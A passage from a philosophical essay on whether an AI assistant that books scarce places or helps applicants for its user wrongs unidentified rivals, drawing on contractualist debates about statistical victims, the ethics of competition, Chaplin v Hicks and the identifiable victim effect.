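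One of Steuwer's arguments does apply to rivals. In Otsuka's Wheel case, a roulette wheel in the sky will kill one of forty million Californians unless the government lets a man in Florida lose a leg. None of the Californians would have been allowed to escape such a small risk by making the man lose his leg, so they can't complain when a government with no special reason to favor them doesn't do it for them. Similarly, a rival would be unreasonable to insist on keeping 0.02 points if the user would lose 20 as a result.

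The drawback is that this comparison leaves out the total loss. A more aggressive agent could raise its user's chance by the same 20 points but waste two places by reserving them under invented names. The rivals would then lose 2.2 places between them, 11 times what the user gains. But each rival's chance would fall by only 0.22 points, so the user's complaint would still be about 90 times as strong as any rival's.

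Frick accepts that complaints are only one part of morality. He thinks the effects on people's well-being also count, and can be decisive when enough people stand to lose. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, replies that an account of these other reasons must itself distinguish small losses that add up to something serious from those that don't, as with the football fans. If it can, it is unclear why we need the discounted complaints as well.

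### Fair shares of risk

Norman Daniels defends a different reason for favoring known victims, which Żuradzki explains with a story about five friends. If nobody acts, Alice will die and so will one of the other four, but no one knows which. A rescuer can save either Alice or the friend who would otherwise die. One person dies either way, but Daniels sees an extra reason to save Alice because he thinks it matters morally when a risk is concentrated on one person. Alice faces certain death, while each of the others has a three-in-four chance of living. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, Daniels writes that he first thought the preference for known victims had no moral force, but later concluded that reasonable people can disagree about it.

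Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, doubts that a chance of surviving is worth anything in itself, since someone who dies is not much better off for having had a good chance of living. Żuradzki adds that a concern for fair chances can also favor people nobody has identified. Suppose five friends will all die unless a rescuer acts, and the rescuer can either save Anthony for certain or save one of the other four at random. The second option gives a chance of surviving to four people instead of one.

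Stefánsson makes the idea more precise in *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, arguing that raising someone's chance of survival by a given amount usually does more moral good the lower that chance is. This would explain why we should try to rescue a trapped miner instead of making a hundred other miners slightly safer, even if each choice saves about one life on average. The trapped miner gets priority because he has almost no chance of survival, whether or not anyone knows his name.

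If the same were true of places, it would matter how the organizer chooses. In a lottery, the user and all the rivals start with a 5% chance of a place. Helping the user raises the user's chance to 25% and lowers the rivals' chances below 5%, so by Stefánsson's principle the rivals lose more than the user gains.

Now suppose the organizer has already ranked the other 999 applicants in a sealed list, and the user gets in only by beating the applicant in 50th place. The help still raises the user's chance from 5% to 25%, but the whole loss falls on that one rival, whose chance drops from 95% to 75%. The user started with a much lower chance, so the principle now favors helping, even though one person bears all the risk. Stefánsson thinks the principle covers things like severe illness but doubts that it extends to every chance of being better or worse off, so it may not apply to yoga classes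 and campsites.

### Giving the complaint to whoever loses

Ex post contractualists think the person who ends up losing can complain about the full loss, even if nobody can say in advance who that will be. When an agent takes the last place in a class that always sells out, whoever misses out can complain about missing a whole class.

With the 1,000 applicants, there is only a 20% chance that anyone loses a place because of the help. According to Steuwer and Francis, the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz would use the full complaint only when we know that somebody will be harmed. Otherwise she would judge by each person's prospects, so here the rivals would again each have a complaint of about 0.02 points.

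Steuwer objects that too much then depends on whether a harm is certain. Suppose a coin toss will harm one of two people. If the coin might land on its edge and harm neither, the harm is no longer certain, but nothing important has changed. Similarly, an agent that takes the last place in a class should face the full complaint even if there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that nobody else wanted it.

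Otsuka avoids this jump by weighting a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the loss, rather than the chance that any particular person will. If there is a 20% chance that someone will lose a place, the complaint is worth a fifth of a place, as strong as the user's.

This raises a problem about who makes the decision. Steuwer imagines a pollutant that will make every Californian lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this, but it carries an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death for each person. If the state government uses it, there is a 63% chance that at least one person will die. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 residents, the chance is only slightly over 1%. Each resident faces the same risk whether the state or the county uses it. But if the ex post view discounts the complaint in this way, each small county could use the chemical and the state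 could not, which Steuwer finds absurd.

A company that makes an assistant seems to face the same puzzle. Suppose helping one user has a 20% chance of depriving a rival of a place. If the company helps 100 users, at least one rival will almost certainly lose a place, though each user's chance of getting one still rises by only 20 percentage points. It seems that each user may accept the help but the company may not offer it. This reasoning compares the users' prospects with the rivals' results. If we judge both sides by their results, some user will also almost certainly get a place only because of the help, and that user would have a full complaint if the company refused. The two sides then balance, whether the decision concerns one user or a hundred. This answer doesn't work in the California case, where the benefit to each person is only a finger and the risk is death.

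### Doomed losers and unlucky ones

Steuwer thinks real chance should reduce a complaint but ignorance shouldn't. He imagines the US president apologizing to the person a policy will kill, either by name, as Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, or as "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", without knowing who that is. Both apologies address one person who is already certain to die, and he thinks the name makes no moral difference. But if a roulette wheel has yet to choose the victim, the apology doesn't yet address anyone in particular, because there are only forty million people who each face a tiny risk.

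Steuwer thinks it is worse to doom someone than to expose them to bad luck. He illustrates this with a story, possibly untrue, about an Allied air base in the Second World War where crews had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. The planners considered loading half the planes with extra bombs instead of fuel for the return flight, so that half the pilots would certainly die and the rest could stay home. This would have doubled the number who survived, but they rejected it. Steuwer thinks the plan would have been just as objectionable if nobody had known which planes could get back when the pilots boarded.

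On his view, it matters a great deal whether the organizer has already ranked the other applicants. Before a lottery, each rival has a complaint over 0.02 points. Once a sealed list exists, the rival in 50th place has a complaint over 20 points, the same as the user's, even though nobody knows who that rival is.

One objection is that if the laws of physics fix every coin toss in advance, all losers are doomed. Steuwer replies that whether an outcome is a matter of chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. A person can choose to toss a coin, but can't choose to toss it with a force of exactly 0.18346 newtons, so for human decisions the outcome is really a matter of chance even if physics determines it. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the outcome is no longer a matter of chance, even though nobody knows it yet.

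His distinction is plausible for the pilots but harder to accept for campsites. A Thursday-night booking takes just as much from the other campers whether the park's computer assigns random numbers on Thursday or Friday. It is hard to see why assigning them on Thursday should make that loss count for a thousand times more.

Zameska thinks it matters more whether the possible victim exists. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver at a person, with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same. But contractualists think we owe a justification to actual people, and firing the revolver to spare the box may risk a real person's life for the sake of no one. Zameska concludes that contractualists must destroy the box, and so can't always treat equal expected losses equally. On this account, knowing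 a victim's name matters only because it is evidence that the victim exists.

Zameska's argument could apply to an agent that can take the last table at either of two restaurants. At the first, a particular customer is waiting and has a one-in-six chance of getting the table if the agent leaves it. At the second, there is a one-in-six chance that someone is waiting, and that person would certainly get the table if the agent left it. If the argument does apply, the agent should choose the second restaurant. But it gives no reason to discount the losses of the 999 applicants, because they all exist.

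The argument also seems to support destroying the box even if there is a one-in-six chance that it contains a hundred people, which is hard to accept. Zameska replies that this implication comes from contractualism's refusal to add people's losses together, and that the theory has similar trouble in cases without any risk.

### Repeating a small risk

In *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, Dougherty (2013) argues that two common beliefs contradict each other. Most people think it would be wrong to cure a billion headaches instead of saving one life. They also think it is fine to expose someone to a tiny risk of death for a small benefit to that person, such as by driving them to the airport.

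He imagines a patient who has swallowed poison. One antidote will certainly save the patient's life but leave a headache. Another also cures the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. If a doctor may give the second antidote to one patient, the doctor may give it to the next, because the second patient's risk doesn't depend on the first. After enough patients, about one in every billion will almost certainly have died and the rest will have no headache, so the doctor will have traded lives for headache cures through a series of permissible choices.

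One reply, which Dougherty takes from Parfit, is that we may ignore a tiny risk only when we don't take it often. Dougherty thinks this is a mistake when the risks are independent. Someone who leaves home on Tuesday and wonders whether the gas is on should consider only Tuesday's risk, however often they took the same risk last month. Dougherty doesn't say which of the two beliefs we should give up.

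The argument matters for a widely used assistant because such an assistant repeats small risks many times. Suppose that each use saves a user ten minutes and has a one-in-a-million chance of making a stranger lose a job. Over a billion uses, users save about 167 million hours and about 1,000 people lose their jobs. Someone who would refuse to take jobs from 1,000 known people to save a billion others ten minutes each can't approve of every use just because its risk is small.

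It may be better to accept the trade, since users save about 167,000 hours for each job lost, or more than 80 years of full-time work. But that argument rests on adding up the gains and losses, so it would be just as good if we knew all 1,000 names.

### Counting small risks without letting them dominate

Francis looks for a position between always adding up harms and never doing so. Many people think that enough lost legs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. On this view, a small harm becomes irrelevant when weighed against a much greater one. We then have to decide whether a tiny risk of death should count as a small harm.

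In one of Francis's cases, eight million New Yorkers each face a one-in-10,000 risk of death, a hundred Texans face certain death, and only one group can be helped. Helping the Texans saves a hundred lives, while helping the New Yorkers saves 800 on average. Frick's method makes each New Yorker's complaint tiny, perhaps too small to count against certain death. Francis thinks these complaints must count, because each New Yorker risks losing the same thing that each Texan will lose.

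But a tiny risk of death shouldn't make all smaller harms irrelevant. We may drive someone with a broken finger to the hospital, though there is a slight chance of killing a pedestrian on the way. Francis therefore argues that the size of the possible loss decides whether a person's claim can be ignored. Both the size and the probability of the loss affect how much the claim adds to the total and whether it can make other people's claims irrelevant.

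Each of the 999 rivals might lose a place, which is what the user hopes to gain, so none of their claims can be ignored. Their expected losses add up to a fifth of a place, the same as the user's expected gain. If the assistant also wasted two places, the rivals' combined claim would be 11 times as strong as the user's. This arithmetic seems right to me, and it doesn't assume that any one rival faces a 20% risk.

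### When nothing settles who lost

Hare's argument is about losses like those in the yoga studio's tumbling drum, where there is no fact about who would otherwise have got in. Each of the others can complain only that their chance of getting in was slightly lower.

Żuradzki quotes two rules that Hare proposes for such cases. Other things being equal, we should do something very good for one person rather than something fairly good for each of several, and we should do something fairly bad to each of several people rather than something very bad to one. Taking a place through the drum is slightly bad for each of the others, while taking it from the first person on a waiting list is very bad for that person. If the rules apply to places, an agent that must do one of these should choose the drum.

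This is only a tie-breaker, though, since Hare also says we have a stronger obligation to help two merely statistical people than one identified person. Żuradzki objects that even the tie-breaker seems arbitrary, because it could make the right choice of vaccine depend on whether the vaccine fails at random or in people with a certain gene.

Otsuka sees no reason for a discount even here. An example in the blog post *Statistical Victims and the Value of Security* helps to show why. A gang exposes ten million people to a one-in-a-million risk of being killed. Extra patrols would halve everyone's risk, which could look like ten million small benefits. But if the police capture the whole gang, they prevent killings that would certainly have happened, which is a large benefit to some people even if the gang had not yet chosen its victims.

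The yoga drum is similar. If the user enters and wins, the other applicants get one whole class fewer between them, even if there is no fact about which of them would have got it.

Francis doubts that this missing class can give anyone a strong complaint, because each applicant has lost only a small chance and there is nobody else to complain. But Francis still counts all those small chances, and they add up to the same amount. The disagreement with Otsuka matters when one side could lose something much bigger than the other, as when a death is weighed against many broken fingers, but not when both sides are competing for the same kind of place.

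### Naming the loser

A simple test for any of these views is to name the loser, change nothing else, and ask whether the verdict should change. Dougherty tries something like this in a footnote. A billion people have swallowed poison. Someone can make enough antidote to save them all, or make a different antidote that also cures headaches but is one vial short, in which case a roulette wheel will decide who goes without. Dougherty thinks it would be wrong to make the second antidote, although each person might reasonably accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death to cure a headache. He then supposes that a man called Smith will be the one to go without, and still thinks it wrong.

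However, naming Smith also raises his risk from one in a billion to certainty. To test the effect of the name alone, we need a loser who is already fixed, like the rival in 50th place on the organizer's sealed list. Suppose the agent opens the list and finds that this rival is Maria Santos. The help lowers her chance of a place from 95% to 75%, whether or not the agent opens the list. The table compares the loss to rivals that counts under each view with the user's gain of 20 points.

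| View | Lottery not yet drawn | Sealed list | Open list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick | 0.02 points for each rival | 0.02 points for each, unless it is easy to find the name | 20 points for Maria |
| Steuwer | 0.02 points for each rival | 20 points for the rival in 50th place | 20 points for Maria |
| Otsuka | a 20% chance that someone loses a place | the same | the same |
| Francis | 0.02 points for each, 20 in total | 0.02 points for each, 20 in total | 20 points for Maria |

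Frick's view is the only one on which opening the list can change the answer. He thinks we should treat the victims as already identified if a test to identify them is simple and costless, but may treat everyone as facing a small risk if the test is extremely costly. Żuradzki points out that the right decision could then depend on the price of a test, or on the decision-maker's willingness to find out. An agent could make its bookings easier to justify by not finding out who else wants them. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* also criticizes ex ante views for giving weight to irrelevant information about identity, and proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

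There is a more direct argument against discounting a loss because its victim is unknown. Before opening the list, the agent knows that it will find one name and that it would give that person's loss full weight, whoever it was. It can therefore conclude, without reading the name, that the loss deserves full weight.

A defender of Frick could answer that the same reasoning would ban a useful vaccine if a few unknown people were fatally allergic to it, since we wouldn't give it to them if we knew who they were. But the reasoning bans the vaccine only if we refuse to weigh those deaths against the combined benefits to everyone else. If we allow that weighing, we can count the deaths in full and still find the vaccine worthwhile.

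Knowing who will die seems to matter more when the benefits are trivial. Francis estimates very roughly that air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems might kill between 100 and 330 people a year. Few people conclude that airlines should stop showing films. But suppose that making the systems instead leaked a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy every year. Francis thinks the case for stopping would then seem much stronger. The middle position can explain this, because a known person's certain death can make small pleasures irrelevant, while a tiny risk to each of many people can't. As in Smith's case, though, the victims are not only known but also certain to die.

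### What ignorance does change

Knowing who the loser is can tell us how much they lose. Suppose the 1,000 people are applying for a first-aid course. For 99% of them, missing it would be a $30 disappointment. The other 1% need the certificate to keep their jobs and would lose $3,000. If the agent knows only that the person it might displace is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the average loss is 0.99 × $30 + 0.01 × $3,000, or about $60.

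The expected loss is $60, twice what a typical applicant would lose. An agent that assumes the loss will fall on a typical applicant will put it at $30, which is too low because a few people have much more at stake. If an agent starts at $60 and then learns who would lose the place, its estimate will usually fall to $30 and occasionally rise to $3,000. The average is still $60, so not knowing who will bear the loss is no reason to use a lower figure.

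The estimate can also depend on who is likely to miss out. If places on the course go to whoever books first, the person who just misses out may have booked late because of a night shift, and may need the certificate more than most. The agent would then have a reason to put the loss above $60, even without knowing who will bear it.

An assistant usually knows much more about its user's needs than about anyone else's. If the user will lose a job without the certificate, $3,000 against an average of $60 is a good reason to help. But the reason is the user's need, and the assistant would also estimate $60 for a user it knew nothing about. An assistant that hears only users' reasons could easily come to treat their rivals as if they had none.

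Finding out about a rival's need may be worthwhile if it takes little effort. For example, a clinic might mark some requests as urgent, and the agent would learn what it needs to know from that mark without learning the patient's name.

### From rescuing people to taking their places

Jones, Alice, the poisoned patients and the New Yorkers are all people whom somebody might rescue. When an agent books a place, however, the person who loses it would have had it if the agent had done nothing. Many philosophers think harming someone is worse than failing to help them. If taking a place counts as harming, the rivals' claims are stronger than they would be in a rescue, but this applies equally to an unknown rival and to Maria Santos.

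Some of the arguments work for both kinds of case. Steuwer discusses Nir Eyal's suggestion that the plan for the bomber pilots was wrong because the commanders would have been killing their own men. Steuwer changes the case so that saboteurs left some planes short of fuel, and the commanders must decide whether to call all the planes back. He thinks it would still be wrong to let the mission continue, although the commanders would not be the killers. Zameska's revolver and box examples already involve killing, so that argument doesn't depend on rescue.

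One reason to give individual chances more importance when we cause harm is that almost anything we do has unpredictable effects. A trip to the shops slightly changes the traffic, and over many years this may lead to a fatal accident that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If we had to treat that unknown victim like a known one, we could hardly do anything. Francis mentions the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's solution, which is to apply the special rule against doing harm only when an act makes somebody significantly worse off in expectation.

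Under that rule, an agent that enters a lottery for its user doesn't break the ban on harming, because each rival loses so little. An agent that removes the first person from a gym's waiting list might break it. But the rivals in the lottery still lose something. A shopping trip is as likely to prevent an accident as to cause one, so its effects roughly cancel out, whereas taking one of a fixed number of places predictably leaves one fewer for everybody else.

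A loss is also harder to compensate when nobody knows who bears it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* discusses the idea that we may take socially useful risks partly because we compensate the people they harm, and argues that ex ante contractualism often can't explain why we should compensate them. A gym can make up for most of a missed class by offering the member a place in the next one, but a camper who never learns that a site came free bears the whole loss. That is a reason to be more careful about losses to people nobody can identify.

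## Whether losing a fair competition is a harm

The arguments about anonymity all depend on the premise that the person who misses out has some grounds for complaint. Many people would say that person has none. With 1,000 applicants for 50 places, 950 had to miss out. The applicants knew this when they applied, and the person the user displaced is just one of the 950.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known defense of this view. Mill writes that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination "reaps benefit from the loss of others", who have wasted their effort and are disappointed. But he thinks humanity does better if such losses don't deter people from pursuing their aims, so the losers have no legal or moral right to protection from them. He thinks society should interfere only when someone wins by fraud, treachery or force, because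 allowing those means is against the general interest.

Mill's argument applies equally when the winner knows who lost. If two friends sit an examination for one post and one wins it by a single mark, the winner owes the other no apology.

Mill adds that bad institutions often cause these conflicts of interest, though some would exist under any institutions. So someone who can't get a consulate appointment may have a good complaint against the consulate for offering too few, but none against the people who got one.

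### A setback or a wrong

Whether losing is a harm depends partly on what "harm" means. Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, distinguishes a setback to a person's interests from a wrong, which violates the person's rights. Either can happen without the other. A patient who agrees to a risky operation and comes out worse has suffered a setback but has not been wronged. Someone who secretly cancels a yoga booking that a stranger had already decided not to use wrongs the stranger without setting back anyone's interests. In considering what the state may forbid, Feinberg counts as harms only setbacks that are also wrongs.

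Losers in a competition have suffered a setback. In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978), Feinberg says they have an interest in achieving a position relative to others, such as victory. He treats competition as one of the complicated cases for which legislators need further principles, so his definitions don't settle whether the losers have also been wronged.

Saying that the losers never had a right to the place mostly restates the conclusion it is meant to support. Wolff, in *Libertarianism, Utility and Economic Competition*, imagines a firm that copies documents by hand and fails when a rival opens a printing press. Its owner could lose just as much if the rival burned down the premises, or if an employee ran off with the year's takings. We need to explain why people have rights against arson and theft but not against a rival's printing press.

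Wolff finds most of the usual reasons for treating competition differently from theft or arson weak. The rival was free to open a press, but that kind of freedom doesn't include setting fire to someone else's. The owner took a risk by going into business, but someone who knowingly buys a cheap house in a high-crime area still has a right not to be burgled. The customers might have left anyway for no reason, but that was also true in the year the employee stole the takings, and the theft still harmed the owner. Wolff ends up close to Mill, holding that competition does the same kind of harm as theft but is justified because it also keeps prices down and quality up.

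The fact that someone had to lose also doesn't justify making a particular person lose. Suppose a village has enough customers for only one of its two bakeries, and one baker burns down the other's shop. The baker can't defend the arson by saying that one bakery had to close, because the fire determined which one did.

The reply does succeed against a different complaint. Heath (2025), in *Hussain on the Market*, argues that a critique of capitalism must identify a problem that other feasible systems don't share, or it is only a complaint about the human condition. By this test, the fact that 950 people miss out is no criticism of an examination for 50 places, since a lottery or a queue would also leave out 950. But an applicant who missed out because a rival forged a reference is complaining about something the organizer could prevent.

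Examinations and job contests have some costs that lotteries don't. Drissen and Engelen, in *Putting yourself on the line*, point out that the losers have spent time and effort competing, and learn that somebody judged them not good enough. In 2012, 3,727 people applied to an Australian medical research council for grants and spent about 550 working years in total on their proposals, or nearly eight weeks each. Only about a fifth succeeded, so more than 400 years of work went into proposals that won nothing. This passes Heath's test, because the council could have avoided much of the waste by drawing lots. But the losers' complaint is mainly against the council, and this waste gives them no complaint against the winners.

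### When competing stops being an excuse

If competition is justified by the good it does, it should stop being justified when it does no good. Cornell (2020), in *Competition Wrongs*, develops this idea from Thomas Nagel's example of a boxing match. Each boxer should try to win without considering the other's interests, because a match between boxers who helped each other would be pointless. Gloves, rules against fouls and a ringside doctor set limits. Cornell thinks business rivals have a similar license to harm each other, but only while their conduct fits the purpose of the competition. When it doesn't, the people who lose out are wronged, even if they never had a right to the customer or the prize.

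The philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared people to swimmers in separate lanes, where nobody has a complaint about losing unless someone crosses into their lane. Cornell thinks this leaves out too much. Suppose an applicant lies to a landlord and gets an apartment that somebody else would have got. The liar deceived only the landlord and did not interfere with the rival's application, but the rival still lost a home because of the lie. An AI assistant usually displaces people in the same indirect way, by writing to the employer or using the organizer's website without dealing with the other applicants.

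A competition seems to justify its losers' losses only if the entrants could accept its rules, they have roughly equal access to help, and it still selects the people it is meant to select. An assistant's help can be consistent with all of these conditions or undermine any of them.

### Rules the entrants could accept

When 1,000 people want 50 campsites, each of them can accept a lottery that gives everyone a 5% chance, because no other rule would give everyone a better chance. Whether people could accept the rule matters more than whether they entered. People who need work can't easily refuse to compete for it, so applying for a job is weak evidence that someone thinks the process is fair.

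Many rules were written before AI agents existed, so a park that releases its campsites at eight o'clock, first come, first served, may have no rule about agents only because nobody expected any. Cornell observes that swimmers who lose to a rival in a new, more buoyant swimsuit can feel wronged even though no rule forbids the suit. So the lack of a ban doesn't show that the other campers could accept an agent that books in a tenth of a second.

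A tactic is not unfair just because it is new, since the first campers with fast internet connections also had an advantage. One possible test is whether people could still accept the rules if everybody used the tactic. If every camper had an equally fast agent, the sites would go roughly at random to people who wanted them, and most campers could accept that. If every ticket buyer opened false accounts, purchase limits would stop working, and only the people willing to open the most accounts would gain.

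### Help for people who couldn't afford it

Cornell denies that anyone has a right to compete on an equal footing, since a small startup hardly competes on equal terms with Google. Mill didn't think an examination was fair only if all the candidates had gone to equally good schools. Equal access to help can therefore only be approximate, and people disagree about how much inequality is acceptable.

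Access is also the best argument for AI help. Wealthier applicants already pay for tutors, résumé writers and admissions consultants. A cheap assistant can give similar help to a newcomer who knows no one in the profession, and a rival who falls behind as a result may have lost only an advantage that money bought.

The strength of this argument depends on who else gets the assistant. Suppose the 100 applicants with five tickets each in the raffle model are the ones who pay consultants. They can expect about 18 of the 50 places. If an assistant then gives everyone else equally good help, the 100 can expect only five places, about 13 fewer, but they seem to have little reason to complain.

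But suppose the assistant reaches only 400 of the other 900. The rest can't afford it, don't trust it or haven't heard of it.

| Applicants | Expected places before the assistant | Expected places after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who pay consultants | 17.9 | 8.3 |
| 400 who get the assistant | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| 500 who have no help | 17.9 | 8.3 |

The 400 gain 19 places. Half of these would otherwise have gone to people who were buying an advantage, and half to people who had no help before and have none now. The 400 can therefore say that the assistant only levels the field for half the people it displaces. Nobody can tell which half a particular loser belongs to, and the fairness argument was supposed to protect those who had no help.

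### Whether the contest still selects the right people

Suttle (2022), in *The puzzle of competitive fairness*, distinguishes markets from examinations and public tenders. In the early 1970s the carmaker British Leyland had a reputation for unreliable cars and lost customers to imports. This was not unfair to the company, because buyers may choose for any reason, good or bad. But if an examiner fails a chemistry student because he dislikes her taste in music, he is obviously treating her unfairly, because the examination exists to test chemistry.

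An assistant that teaches a student chemistry for three months makes her better at what the examination tests. If it gives her the answers during the examination, her mark no longer shows what she knows. Whoever she displaces loses the same place in both cases, but she has wronged them only in the second. The same kind of help can therefore be fair in one contest and unfair in another. Correcting the spelling in a welder's job application removes a distraction, but in a copy editor's application it hides how well the applicant spells, which the employer wants to know.

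A contest can also stop selecting well when nobody has cheated. Galdin and Silbert found that tailored letters no longer predicted good work. Each applicant may have written an honest letter, so it would be harsh to say that any of them wronged a rival. But Mill's defense of their success is weaker now, because it depends on the competition doing good, and the competition does less of it.

People can disagree about what a contest is for. Apple organized publishers against Amazon, which was selling e-books for $9.99, and prices rose. In 2015 an American appeals court ruled, two to one, that Apple had broken antitrust law. The dissenting judge thought Apple had helped competition by breaking into a market that Amazon dominated. Cornell thinks that whether Apple wronged Amazon depends on which view of the market is right. The reason a park releases campsites at eight in the morning can be just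 as hard to determine. If the park wants to reward people who care enough to get up, an agent that books while its user sleeps defeats that purpose. If the park only wants a system that is simple to run, the agent doesn't defeat its purpose, and any objection has to be about access.

### The actress who missed her audition

English courts have had to put a money value on a lost chance of winning. The Court of Appeal's *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911) concerned a contest that the actor and manager Seymour Hicks announced in a London newspaper in 1908. He offered three-year engagements to twelve women, four at £5 a week, four at £4 and four at £3. About 6,000 sent in photographs, many more than he had planned for, so he changed the terms. He or his committee would pick about 300, readers in ten districts would vote for their favorites, and Hicks would see the top five from each district and choose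 the twelve.

Miss Chaplin, who had agreed to the new terms, came first in her district. On January 4, 1909, Hicks's secretary wrote to her London address, asking her to come to the Aldwych Theatre two days later. She was working in Dundee, and the letter reached her there too late. The other 49 women kept their appointments, and Hicks chose twelve of them. Chaplin sued, and the jury found that Hicks hadn't taken reasonable steps to give her an opportunity to appear and awarded her £100.

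Hicks's barrister argued on appeal that Chaplin should get only a token sum because nobody could know whether Hicks would have chosen her. All three judges disagreed. Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton called "expulsion from a limited class of competitors" an injury, and possibly a very substantial one. He imagined a clerk who takes a five-year post because his employer promises to promote two out of every five clerks at the end. If the employer breaks the promise, the clerk has lost something valuable, even though he would probably have missed the promotion.

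With twelve engagements for 50 finalists, the average chance was 24%. The blog post *Chaplin v Hicks* (2021) calculates that the engagements paid £624 on average. A 24% chance of that was worth about £150, well above the £100 the jury awarded. No record of the jury's reasoning survives, but it may have allowed for what a working actress would have earned in those three years anyway. If an engagement would have left her £417 better off, a 24% chance of one was worth £100.

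Hicks turned down 37 of the 49 women he saw. Each of them had certainly lost the engagement she came for, but none had a claim. There was a 76% chance that he would have turned Chaplin down too, in which case she lost nothing, yet she got £100 because he had broken his promise to consider her.

Her absence also raised the others' average chance from 12 in 50 to 12 in 49, or by about half a percentage point. There was roughly a one-in-four chance that one of the twelve winners owed her engagement to the late letter, but nobody could have said which one. That woman would have done nothing wrong, and Chaplin's claim was only against Hicks.

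The ruling doesn't mean people can sue over every small reduction in their chances. Lord Justice Farwell said the case would have been "very different" if Chaplin had never reached the final, and that for a very slender chance a jury could properly award only a shilling. At the start, with 6,000 entrants, the average chance was one in 500. When an assistant helps one of 1,000 applicants for 50 places, each rival loses only a tenth of that chance, and nobody has broken a promise to them. A court has a good practical reason to ignore such a loss, since 999 lawsuits would cost far more than the fifth of a place at stake, but that doesn't show the fifth of a place is worth nothing.

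A lost chance can also turn out to have been worthless. Farwell quoted a textbook's account of a Pennsylvania case in which a carrier's negligence kept a man's entry out of a competition. A member of the prize committee testified that the entry would have lost anyway, so the man received only nominal damages. If an agent deletes the 80th name on a waiting list for a yoga class, that person probably loses nothing, though the deletion still wrongs them in Feinberg's sense. Deleting the first name, as an agent did at the Melbourne gym, is much closer to what happened to Chaplin, except that the user had not promised the other member anything.

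### Doctors, lawyers and other advocates

Some jobs consist of favoring one person over others. In a tribute to the legal scholar Charles Fried, Kennedy (2025) recalls Fried's defense of lawyers who fight hard for unsavory clients. Fried compared a lawyer to a special-purpose friend, and thought we are "entitled to reserve a portion of our concern" for whomever we choose. One could argue that an AI assistant may favor its user for the same reason.

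Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and three patients who may need it, each with a doctor. One doctor tells the bed manager that her patient's oxygen level is falling, and the patient gets the bed. She may have left a patient she has never seen with a worse chance of recovery, but few people would blame her. She knows her own patient best, and the others have doctors to speak for them. The manager hears from all three doctors before deciding who needs the bed most, and learns more about all the patients because each doctor concentrates on one.

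But the doctor may not invent a lower oxygen level or remove another patient's name from the list. Either would be wrong whether or not she knew who the other patients were. Even if she did, perhaps because one was her neighbor, it would still be fine to describe her own patient's condition honestly to the manager.

An AI assistant often works without the arrangements that make the doctor's partiality harmless. A first-come booking site has nobody like the bed manager to compare what people need. The other applicants may also have no assistant, like two patients whose doctors aren't on duty. If the bed manager heard only from the third patient's doctor, he might give the bed to the wrong person even if everything that doctor said was true.

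The same assistant may also be working for several of the rivals. A law firm normally can't represent both sides in a lawsuit, but a popular assistant could easily write letters for 20 people who want the same job. It can help each of them present the facts well, much as a teacher writes references for a whole class, but it can't favor each of them over the other 19, as a friend might.

Fried's license also covers only part of our concern, so some is left for everyone else. A doctor whose patient is nearly well shouldn't press for the last bed if she knows someone else is dying. Cornell suggests that even an ordinary purchase can wrong someone if it is wasteful enough, such as buying the last carton of milk just to pour it down the drain. An agent comes close to this if it books the last place in a class for a user who will probably stay home.

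### How much anonymity explains

Large contests usually have losers we can't identify and rules that most people accept. So we can easily mistake an effect of the rules for an effect of anonymity. To separate the two, we need cases in which a known person loses fairly and cases in which an unknown person loses unfairly.

| | Known loser | Unknown loser |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | The friend who came second by one mark | The applicant who came 51st because a rival had studied with an assistant |
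| Unfair | Miss Chaplin, whose invitation came too late | The fan who missed a concert because a broker got round the ticket limit |

Neither person in the first row has a complaint against the winner, but both people in the second row have a complaint against someone. How a person lost therefore matters much more than whether we know their name, which matters very little. What looks like permission to take places from strangers is mostly permission to compete fairly, and it applies to competing with friends too. If an agent breaks fair rules, not knowing who lost doesn't excuse its user.

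The number of rivals might itself still matter. Hussain (2020) objects to institutions that pit people against each other, so that one person can get something important only by defeating someone else's plans. Kendall, in *The more the merrier*, argues that this is much less of a problem in a crowd, because with about a hundred rivals each can have almost full solidarity with each of the others. This may be why a big lottery feels friendlier than a duel. But the argument is about how rivals relate to one another, and it doesn't change the size of the loss when someone takes a place unfairly, which is one whole place however many people hoped for it.

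Fair rules don't make a loss smaller, either. Wolff quotes Jeremy Bentham's 1828 advice on introducing the printing press in Tripoli and Greece. Bentham wanted the press, but he asked that it put no scribes out of work unless someone had found them equally good jobs.

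## How people and AI models treat losers they cannot identify

Schelling's example of a six-year-old girl suggests that people care more about a named loser than an unnamed one, even though the arguments so far suggest that the name should matter little. Psychologists call the tendency to do more for a known victim the identifiable victim effect, and have been testing it since the 1990s.

### Four explanations

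Jenni and Loewenstein tested each of the four differences they had listed between known and unknown victims. In their first study, 127 people read pairs of short scenarios that differed in only one of these ways. Eighty-six people rated each scenario separately, with other questions in between, and the other 41 saw both together and chose the more important one.

Only the share of the at-risk group that would be saved clearly mattered both when people rated programs separately and when they compared them directly. One road safety program would save all 25 people who die each year at a certain highway interchange, and another would save 25 of the 50,000 who die each year on all American roads. In the separate ratings, 51% of people put the first program higher and 15% the second. In the direct comparison, 51% chose the first and 7% the second.

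People also rated ten certain deaths from contaminated yogurt as more serious than a risk that would kill ten on average, but this difference mostly disappeared when they saw both cases together. Describing a crash victim as a young secretary on her way to see her parents made no clear difference. A second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, again found an effect only for the share of the group, and that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

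If people respond to shares, they may see the same missed place as trivial or serious depending on which group they compare it with.

### A loser already chosen but never named

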